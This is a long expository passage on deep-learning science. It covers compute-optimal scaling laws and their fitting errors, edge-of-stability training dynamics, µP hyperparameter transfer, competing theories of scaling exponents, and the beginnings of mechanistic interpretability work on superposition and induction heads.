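Two years later a DeepMind team reached different advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million parameters to more than 16 billion, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. One was to train each size of model for several different lengths of time and record which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each, which gave a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. The remaining way was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

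L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is supposed to be the loss of a perfect predictor, A/N^α the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β the loss added by its limited training data. Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with using this form earlier.

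Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly C = 6ND. To find the best division, one replaces D with C/6N and looks for the N at which the loss stops falling. There a slightly larger model gains exactly as much from its size as it loses from having fewer tokens, which means that

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C to the power β/(α + β), or about 0.45 with the published constants. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. By all three estimates, parameters and tokens should grow at roughly equal rates, so a model twice as large needs about twice as much text.

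DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher, which it had trained on 300 billion tokens. For similar compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses:

| | Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
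| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.99 |

Gopher has a smaller penalty for size than Chinchilla, but its larger penalty for training on less text outweighs that advantage. The small difference in loss means that Chinchilla should give the correct next token about 6 percent more probability than Gopher does, as a geometric average over the text.

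Chinchilla did beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0 on a broad set of exam questions. The team had also changed the optimizer and the way it split text into tokens, so this was not a perfectly controlled experiment of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for. In a smaller, better controlled test, the team used the same compute to train two models of the same proportions. The model with 2.80 billion parameters, the size the team's own law recommended, performed better than the one with 4.74 billion, the size Kaplan's law recommended.

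### The GPT-4 forecast

The most impressive forecast of a loss that any developer has described came from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from smaller models that it had trained by the same method with up to 10,000 times less compute. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the floor. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and used none of the run's own partial results. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The final loss landed very close to the fitted curve.

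This prediction deserves considerable weight as evidence because OpenAI made it when the large run had barely started, so nobody could have adjusted the formula to fit the result. The large model was also far bigger than the small models behind the prediction. OpenAI wanted to predict the result because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat with different settings.

But nobody outside OpenAI can check the forecast in detail. The report graphs the match but gives no figure for the error, and OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data. We also don't know how many similar forecasts, at OpenAI or elsewhere, failed and went unpublished. And OpenAI had spent much of the project building training methods that would behave predictably at different scales, so the success shows that engineers can make a training process regular enough to forecast, but not that every training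 process is.

### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's both found clean power laws over a wide range, but the laws implied different model sizes for the same increase in compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large under Kaplan's law and about 3.2 times as large under Hoffmann's. The difference compounds with each further factor of ten. Developers had followed Kaplan's law. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

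Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models, and had used losses from partway through to estimate how a model would do with less data. At that point the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than if the schedule had ended there. This made short training look less effective than it is, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the curve bends slightly as models get larger.

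*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result. The experimenters copied Kaplan's batch size and learning-rate schedule, and left the network's last layer out of the parameter count. They recovered a law close to one that Kaplan's team had plotted, with an exponent of 0.88. The schedule began with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rose slowly over about 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters would have finished training before the warm-up ended.

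This episode can be read as a success for the field, because researchers found a disagreement, traced it to particular choices and reproduced the error on purpose. But it is also a warning, because Kaplan's points fit a straight line well even though that line described only one way of training and would shift under a better one.

The contradiction that led Kaplan's team to predict a breakdown came largely from their advice to use so little data. Under the corrected advice, data grows as the square root of compute. The data law then allows loss to fall as compute to the power −0.048, almost the same as the −0.050 in the compute law.

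### The mistake in Chinchilla's own fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that Hoffmann's formula also had an error. They didn't have the original data, so they took a graph from the PDF of Hoffmann's paper, read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and worked out the loss from the dot's color. The published formula did not fit the roughly 240 usable training runs they recovered this way.

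It also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The reported uncertainty was far too small. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had done fewer than 500.

There were two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. More importantly, DeepMind's fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Refitting gave

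L(N,D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods. So the correction left Chinchilla's practical advice stronger than before.

It gave much stronger reason to doubt that the constants have a meaning of their own. B became five times as large, and the floor, which is supposed to be the unpredictability of text itself, rose from 1.69 to 1.82. Yet the predicted losses hardly changed. Chinchilla's rose from 1.94 to 1.97, and Gopher's from 1.99 to 2.00. A change in one constant can largely cancel a change in another over the range where there is data. Anyone trying to derive the laws from deeper principles has to be careful about this, because the exponent of 0.28 that a theory might have set out to explain came from a fitting error.

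### Different formulas through the same points

The problem is wider than one faulty program. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of training runs by the standard procedure. They then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

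Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit by between 2 and 180 percent. A better search doesn't remove the whole problem, because on artificial data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they implied. Their algorithm calculates the full range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits, so developers can see it before committing to a large run.

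These factors would seem smaller if they were expressed as errors in the loss. By Chinchilla's published formula, fourteen times the compute lowers the loss by only about 4 percent. A forecast of the loss can therefore be very good while a forecast of the compute needed to reach a particular loss is poor. This helps explain how OpenAI succeeded despite the ambiguity, since it was predicting the loss. But OpenAI reported only one fitted curve, so we can't tell how many other curves would have fit the same small models and missed GPT-4.

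Researchers haven't settled on the form of the formula either. Chinchilla's adds the penalties for size and data, while Kaplan's combines them so that each affects the other. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that restores this coupling. When fitted to a full set of runs from a collection called Farseer, the two had similar errors far beyond the fitted range, 2.46 and 2.32. When fitted to only an L-shaped portion of the runs, Chinchilla's error rose to 9.82, while the coupled formula's was 1.57. The coupled formula was not always the best, since a second variant of Chinchilla's formula had the lowest error on the full set. Within the range of the data, both the Chinchilla and coupled formulas accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the full set, so they barely differed on the usual measure of fit.

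### Bends, datasets and architectures

A scaling curve can also bend. Hoffmann and colleagues found a mild bend in their results, where a line fitted to the smallest third of the points gave a different forecast from one fitted to the largest third. They left the bend out of their formula and noted that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

Villalobos, who reviewed the literature for the research group Epoch AI, describes a formula for such cases, the broken neural scaling law. With a single bend it is

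L(D) = E + bD^(−c₀) · (1 + (D/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

The bend occurs around d₁. When D is much smaller than d₁, the factor in parentheses is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When D is much larger, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f₁ sets how gradual the change is. Each additional bend requires another factor with three more constants. The formula fits many curves, but it has the same weakness as Ptolemy's epicycles, since one can always add another bend afterwards. Villalobos reports that it is hard to detect a later bend from small runs. If the bend is sharp, runs with D below d₁ contain almost no information about it.

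The constants also depend on the data. Kaplan and colleagues say that theirs depend partly on how text is split into tokens and so have no fundamental meaning. Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and data changes less from one dataset to another. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on a web dataset and on computer code, they found exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. Besiroglu and colleagues mention later work that also found that model size and data should grow at roughly the same rate, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the data was better. Villalobos cites a result in which the loss on some tasks fell exponentially with the amount of data, faster than any power law, when researchers selected the examples carefully.

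Most small changes to a network's architecture shift the curve without changing its slope. But the slope does depend on what one measures. In Hestness's image experiments, the exponent was 0.31 when the network's first guess had to be right and 0.49 when any of its first five could be.

All of Chinchilla's laws also assume a supply of new text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them to training runs that made less than one full pass through the data, and they claim that the results hold across datasets only under that condition. The fit does not cover a developer who runs out of new text and trains on the same text again. Kaplan's law for limited data allows repetition, provided that training stops before the model starts to do worse on new text. It predicts the developer's final loss, which only a larger dataset would lower.

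### Cheap use and overtraining

The best division of compute also depends on how much people will use the model, because a larger model needs more compute every time it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss only for a fixed training budget. To reduce the compute needed to run a model, developers now often train a small one on far more text than this.

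With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that a model half the size of Chinchilla would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach the same loss. Training it would take about 30 percent more compute, but each use would take roughly half as much. For a model with millions of users, that saving is clearly worth the extra training. However, the formula may be less accurate at this ratio, about 100 tokens per parameter, because it was fitted mainly to models trained on far less text per parameter.

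### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since 2024, and no scaling law for pretraining covers it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the practice as "more art than science" and try to supply a law. They measured the pass rate, which is the share of problems a model answers correctly, on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had held back from training. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so they used an S-shaped curve:

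R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model reaches half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model reaches 90 percent of that gain at nine times C_mid.

They used more than 400,000 processor-hours. After comparing many training choices, they combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 processor-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest of the run. On a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 processor-hours closely matched the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two to three times the processor-hours used to fit the curves, far less than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. They also predict the rest of a run already under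 way, whereas OpenAI predicted a new run from other models.

The ceiling depended on the recipe. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, which recalls the stories Rahimi and Recht told about rounding. Some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose by early results would have chosen wrongly. Like Hestness's lines, the curves help developers compare methods using little compute. But Khatri and colleagues claim predictability only for stable recipes. Some of the choices they tried became unstable after about 4,000 hours, and the curve doesn't predict when that will happen.

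*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, forecasts were reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit. They were less reliable in coding and planning, where training was noisier. The two laws cannot both hold in the long run, because the first has a ceiling and the second would take the pass rate above 100 percent. But most runs stop long before a ceiling would be visible, so developers usually cannot tell from their data how much more the pass rate could improve.

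### What the laws can forecast and control

Scaling laws mainly provide the first of the four abilities a field may have, which is to predict the next measurement when it resembles earlier ones. They do this about as well as anything in engineering when the measurement is a single average and developers keep the recipe fixed. New kinds of cases have mostly needed new constants, and reinforcement learning needed a new formula. Kaplan's finding about text unlike the training data, such as books or Wikipedia, comes closest to an exception. A model's loss on such text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it improved in step with the loss on the training distribution. This regularity extends beyond the training data, although it still concerns the prediction of ordinary text.

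The laws also help developers choose a model size and dataset to reach a particular loss, and Chinchilla changed how they make that choice. Developers have much less control over how quickly loss falls. Hestness and colleagues looked for anything that would make the line steeper and found nothing, and it is hard to know where to look without knowing what sets the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing what the molecules do. They hoped somebody would find a theory that explains the scaling laws as statistical mechanics explains the gas law. Such a theory might also explain where the scaling laws stop working.

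## Attempts to explain the regularities

Nobody has yet found the theory of scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues hoped for. But theorists have largely explained another regularity of training, which concerns the curvature of the loss as a function of the weights.

### The edge of stability

One can picture the loss as a landscape in which every setting of the weights has a height. From any point, the ground curves more in some directions than in others. The sharpness is the curvature in the direction where it curves most. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)

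Sharpness limits how large a learning rate can safely be. Suppose there is only one weight, x, and the loss is ½λx², so the curvature is λ and the minimum is at zero. The slope is λx, and one step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλx(t) = (1 − ηλ)x(t)

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a curvature of 20 as an example. With a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is −0.8. The weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands closer each time, and after ten steps it is about 11 percent as far away as at the start. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the weight is six times as far away. The boundary lies where the factor is −1, which means a curvature of

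λ = 2/η

With many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each principal direction of curvature, so the sharpest direction decides whether training is stable.

Cohen and colleagues found that training usually reaches this threshold and still succeeds. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set to compute every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it leveled off near 200. From then on, the loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped near 300.

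Developers could avoid the edge only by training very slowly. Cohen and colleagues trained one image classifier with extremely small steps, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold at that peak would require a learning rate under 0.0009.

The threshold also moves when the update rule changes. Many developers add momentum, which carries over a fraction m of each step into the next. On a quadratic loss, the standard form of momentum raises the threshold to (2 + 2m)/η, so with a learning rate η of 0.01 and m = 0.9, the threshold is 380 instead of 200. In experiments with several values of m, the sharpness rose to the new threshold and leveled off there. This resembles, on a small scale, what Newton's theory did for Kepler's laws, because the same principle correctly predicts the result under different conditions.

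### Why training does not diverge

The quadratic calculation accounts for the value 2/η, but it also implies that training should diverge soon after the sharpness passes it. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why this doesn't happen. The curvature of a real loss, unlike that of a quadratic, changes from place to place.

A simplified version of their argument uses a valley whose walls get steeper farther along. Let x be the distance from the valley floor, z the position along the valley, and S(z) the steepness of the walls, so that the loss is ½S(z)x². The slope along the valley is ½S′(z)x², which is zero on the floor. When the instability makes the weights bounce from wall to wall, x² is large on both sides, so gradient descent also moves them along the valley to where the walls are less steep, which reduces the sharpness.

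Damian and colleagues describe the process with two equations. Here x is the displacement in the unstable direction, and y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η:

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t)

y(t+1) ≈ y(t) + η(a − bx(t)²/2)

The constant a is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and b sets how strongly the bouncing lowers it. While x is small, the sharpness climbs, and once y is positive, the bounces grow. When x² exceeds 2a/b, the sharpness starts to fall, and once y is negative, the bounces shrink and the cycle begins again. After a change of variables, these are the equations ecologists use to model predator and prey populations. Overall, gradient descent reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness close to or below 2/η.

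This account assumes that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising and that only one direction is unstable. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyzed a simple constructed function and explained why its sharpness ends up just below 2/η.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) handled several unstable directions by deriving an equation for the smoothed path of the weights instead of tracking each bounce. In the equation, the weights move downhill on the loss and also away from regions of high curvature. The bounces enter only through their average size and direction, much as the theory of gases uses the average behavior of molecules. When the team compared the equation with real training on six kinds of network, it generally predicted the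 smoothed loss curve and the path of the weights accurately.

The derivation is informal, so its support comes from these experiments. It covers only full-batch training without momentum, and the calculation takes too much computing power for large networks. It becomes less accurate at high learning rates and in networks with abrupt components such as the ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for any negative input. It also assumes that sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues report proofs of this rise for a simplified class of networks, but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

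### The edge in language-model training

Developers of language models compute each training step from a batch of the data rather than all of it, and they usually use an optimizer such as AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) notes that the original results hold mainly for full or very large batches. It describes a related boundary for smaller batches, at which shrinking the batch can make the quadratic approximation diverge.

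In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (October 2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues tested language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated training at learning rates around the one in use. A model was at the edge of stability if the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverged was close to the real one.

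Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability. But training left the edge when the learning rate became low enough, as it often does late in a run, and the edge did not appear when batches were small. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the quadratic approximation diverged at a tenth of the rate in use, while real training continued but reached a worse final loss. The loss also curved slightly downward in some directions, which makes a quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate, so Cai and colleagues had to correct for this before they could look for the edge.

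The law is now known to have exceptions, and researchers have begun to identify where they occur. The edge tends to appear at larger batch sizes for datasets on which training tolerates larger batches, but this is also an empirical pattern that no one has derived.

### Solvable models and infinitely wide networks

Theorists also try to derive results from networks simple enough to solve exactly. If one removes the nonlinear step from every neuron, the network can only multiply its input by fixed numbers, but its training remains complicated because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. In the smallest example, two weights u and v in a row multiply the input by uv, and the network should learn to multiply by s. If both weights start out small and equal and the steps are tiny, the product w = uv follows

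dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

At first w barely changes, then it rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, w reaches half of s after 1.0 units of time if s is 4, and after about 3.5 units if s is 1. A network learning several such patterns therefore learns the strongest first. Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues (2014) with showing that larger linear networks split into independent patterns of this kind, given suitable data and starting weights. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first, but no exact solution covers them.

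Another approach is to let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. With the usual starting weights, each weight then barely moves during training, but together the changes have a large effect on the output. Training reduces to a form of linear regression, and theorists can accurately predict the error on new data. They call this regime lazy because the hidden features stay as they were at the start. The theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

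Making the last layer's starting weights much smaller forces the rest of the network to change more, so the features adapt to the data, which is called the rich regime. The difference also appears in small networks. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a 200-neuron network learned to imitate another network. Its weights grew and lined up with the directions the other network used when its output was scaled by 0.1, but hardly moved when the scale was 30, though the loss still fell.

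Real networks are finite, and many theorists assume they are noisy approximations to infinite ones, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that nothing else can provide.

### Maximal update parameterization

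Work on the rich regime led to maximal update parameterization, or µP, probably the theory's best-known practical result. µP is a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. Without such rules, the best learning rate depends on the width. In one image classifier, it shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, and the best rate for the narrowest network worked very badly on the widest.

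A neuron adds up signals from the n neurons in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight. The weights are random at first, so many contributions cancel and the total grows only in proportion to √n. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight according to the signal passing through it, so the changes mostly reinforce one another and their total grows in proportion to n. At the same learning rate, one step therefore disturbs a wide network much more than a narrow one.

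µP corrects for this. With the Adam optimizer, on which AdamW is based, the learning rate for the hidden layers should be proportional to 1/n. A network 32 times as wide gets 1/32 of the rate there, while the rate for the first layer stays the same. The output layer also starts with smaller weights than usual. Each update then changes the network's internal signals by about the same amount at every width, so the best base learning rate should settle down as the width increases.

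Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this on transformers in *Tensor Programs V*. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining. Published results are a loose standard because they depend on how carefully the GPT-3 model was tuned. The paper's graphs of loss against learning rate are better evidence. They show that the learning rate with the lowest loss stays nearly the same across widths under µP but shifts under the standard rules.

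Yang and colleagues gave a theoretical justification for transferring settings across widths, but relied on experiments for depth, batch size and length of training. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting did not transfer. Simon and colleagues add that the derivation is for infinite width and does not fully explain why the best settings already stabilize at the widths people use.

In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found a more serious problem. µP assumes that updates align with a layer's inputs more strongly than the existing weights do, and that this advantage grows with network width. In the language models they trained, this was true only briefly at the start of training, after which the advantage disappeared at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed updates of the same size relative to their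 weights.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, affects how well the best learning rate for one network transfers to a wider one. Eventually the size of an update relative to the weights depends on the square root of the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. If a network becomes four times as wide, µP divides the learning rate by four. If the decay setting is unchanged, relative updates end up half as large, as µP's theory requires, but the best learning rate transfers poorly. If developers multiply the decay setting by four, relative updates stay the same size, which contradicts µP's theory, but the learning rate transfers well.

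Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP works mainly by making wide networks take smaller steps early in training, and that a stronger warm-up can provide most of the benefit. µP has given developers control over training, although the central assumption of its derivation fails for most of a run.

### Rival accounts of the scaling exponent

Cohen and colleagues point out that their equation explaining the edge of stability treats the loss as a black box and never uses the fact that it comes from a neural network. The value 2/η follows from the update rule. The scaling exponent probably also depends on the data, and theorists have several competing explanations for it.

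Sharma and Kaplan start from the number of independent ways the data varies, which they call the dimension d of the data manifold. They suppose that a network uses its N parameters to divide the space of possible inputs into about N regions and fits a simple function in each. Making the regions half as wide in every dimension takes 2^d times as many parameters. If these functions are linear, the error falls to a quarter, and a loss that depends on the squared error falls to a sixteenth. The loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d).

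Kaplan's fitted exponent of 0.076 would mean that text has about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would mean 11 or 12. The estimates differ so much partly because Chinchilla's formula includes a nonzero minimum loss and Kaplan's does not. Anyone proposing a theory of exponents has to specify which of these numbers it is meant to explain.

Other theorists start from power laws already present in the data. Statisticians can break a dataset into independent patterns and rank them by strength. If the strength of the pattern at rank k is proportional to k^(−1−a), and a network with N parameters captures the strongest N patterns, the strengths of the patterns it misses add up to roughly N^(−a). The scaling exponent is then a, which researchers could measure before training a network. These calculations work well for networks in the lazy regime but are harder to justify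 when features change during training.

Michaud and colleagues propose that networks learn discrete skills, starting with the most frequently useful. If the frequency of the skill at rank k is proportional to k^(−1−a), the frequencies of the unlearned skills again add up to a total proportional to N^(−a). This would explain how the average loss can fall smoothly even if a network learns each skill suddenly. Because statistical patterns would produce the same sum, researchers cannot tell from a good fit to the scaling law whether skills or patterns are responsible.

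If every skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the skills account also predicts that the exponent for data will be a/(1 + a), where a is the exponent for parameters. The data exponent should therefore always be the smaller of the two. Kaplan's fit gives 0.076 for parameters, which implies 0.071 for data, but the fitted value is 0.095. For the corrected Chinchilla fit, the predicted data exponent is 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37. These results count against the simplest version of the account, although such fits do not determine the exponents precisely.

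Liu and colleagues attribute the scaling to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Random directions in n dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/n, so if interference between features dominates the loss, doubling the width should halve it. When developers increase depth along with width, the parameter count grows roughly as the cube of the width, so the exponent should be about 1/3, which is close to Chinchilla's 0.348 but far from Kaplan's 0.076. If superposition explains the scaling, the exponent should depend much less on the dataset than it would under the manifold account. However, Simon and colleagues say that measured exponents do not look like simple fractions.

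A 2026 attempt by Cagnetta and colleagues comes closest to a derivation. It uses two measurements of the text. The first is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, as n^(−β), and the second is how fast uncertainty about the next token approaches its minimum as the context length n grows, as n^(−γ). Detecting a correlation half as strong takes four times as much data, so D tokens reveal correlations up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). The reducible part of the loss should then fall as D^(−γ/(2β)). This exponent is derived without fitting a trained network's loss. The theory covers only the case in which data is the limiting resource, so the exponent for model size remains unexplained.

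Simon and colleagues count this as progress, but no theory has yet predicted exponents across realistic settings, which they regard as the decisive test. There is also evidence that the architecture and optimizer affect the exponent. If they do, it cannot be predicted from measurements of the data alone.

### Whether the theory has been useful

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 LessWrong post, responds to the paper by Simon and colleagues. The reviewer thinks the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, people have so far used learning mechanics mainly "to retrodict known empirical phenomena", meaning to explain results they already had. The reviewer considers µP the notable exception but adds that researchers can also derive such rules by experiment or from toy models. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic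 theories of this kind did not help them with large language models.

Simon and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, and argue that "local theories" of small parts of the process are already useful. Their examples include scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data, and new optimizers.

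Including scaling laws is generous, since engineers use them without any derivation. The case for µP is stronger. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that used versions of it, and they mention signs that Llama 4 and Grok-2 used something similar. This evidence that µP is used is stronger than the reviewer's conversations suggesting it isn't. The point about toy models is also weak, because simple solvable models are part of what Simon and colleagues mean by learning mechanics.

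The criticism that theorists have explained these regularities only after the fact is mostly fair. They explained the edge of stability after others had measured it, and most accounts of the scaling exponent came after the scaling laws. Theorists did predict some narrower results, such as the new threshold under momentum and the paths of the weights.

A commenter on the review argues that, since sophisticated theories of learning have done poorly at explaining the largest models, the missing complexity may lie in the data. The commenter compares this to physics, where almost anything can behave like a gas, but the strength of a piece of metal depends on the details of the sample. The reviewer replies that a 2016 result had already shown the need to consider what a network is learning, because networks could fit random labels, from which nothing generalizes. The reviewer also doubts that a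 theory of data would be more useful. In the reviewer's view, toy models of superposition have been more useful in practice than the rest of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses techniques derived from them.

The review's complaint about breadth is harder to answer. Learning mechanics describes averages over many weights and examples, and is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned. The reviewer argues that even if it succeeded completely, nobody could use it to audit a particular model.

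## Circuits: the mechanisms found inside trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study particular networks, which learning mechanics does not cover. They have explained a few small networks almost completely. In large language models, they have found only some of the mechanisms, and they disagree about how valuable those findings are.

### Features, superposition and dictionaries

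A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of its input. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and blocks of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately. Both add their results to the stream. At the end, the network turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations.

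Researchers want to break these activations into features, the properties of the input or task that the network represents. They first tried single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, and which came up earlier as a possible cause of the scaling exponent. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others, and later layers can read a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, it reads as 1. The other two read as cos 120°, or −0.5, and a ReLU turns these negative numbers into zero. When the first two features are active together, each reads as only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works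 well if features seldom occur together.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to undo this packing. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, the d's are directions, and each f measures how strongly its direction is present. The set of directions, called the dictionary, usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), which pushes most of the f's to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is active and give the entry a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

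A label for what a component does is only a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the network. Researchers can delete a component (ablation), add more of a feature's direction (steering), or replace one feature with another (swapping). If they understand the component, they should be able to predict how the output will change and which outputs will stay the same.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions "Professor Okafor" and later reaches the word "Professor" again. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each word into the position after it, so the position of "Okafor" records that "Professor" came before. The other head, called the induction head, uses this record to attend to "Okafor" and raise its logit as the next word. The rule works for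 any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as predicting the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones, and measured it as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and the loss at the 50th. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which this difference grew sharply, a bump appeared in the training loss, and induction heads formed.

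To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely form as it improves, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in ways that altered when the heads could form. The improvement in in-context learning shifted at the same time as the heads. When they deleted the heads from small trained models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. The analysis covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations. Even so, they rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal only for small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational for large models.

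*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the change in loss on a simpler task, in which a small network had to choose one of five labels using two labeled examples in its context. For a while it chose at random between the two labels it could see, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction circuits formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. When the experimenters cut the direct route from the first layer's heads to the output, accuracy fell by only 0.01 of a percentage point, so by then these heads mattered only through their effect on the second layer. The same cut did more harm earlier in training.

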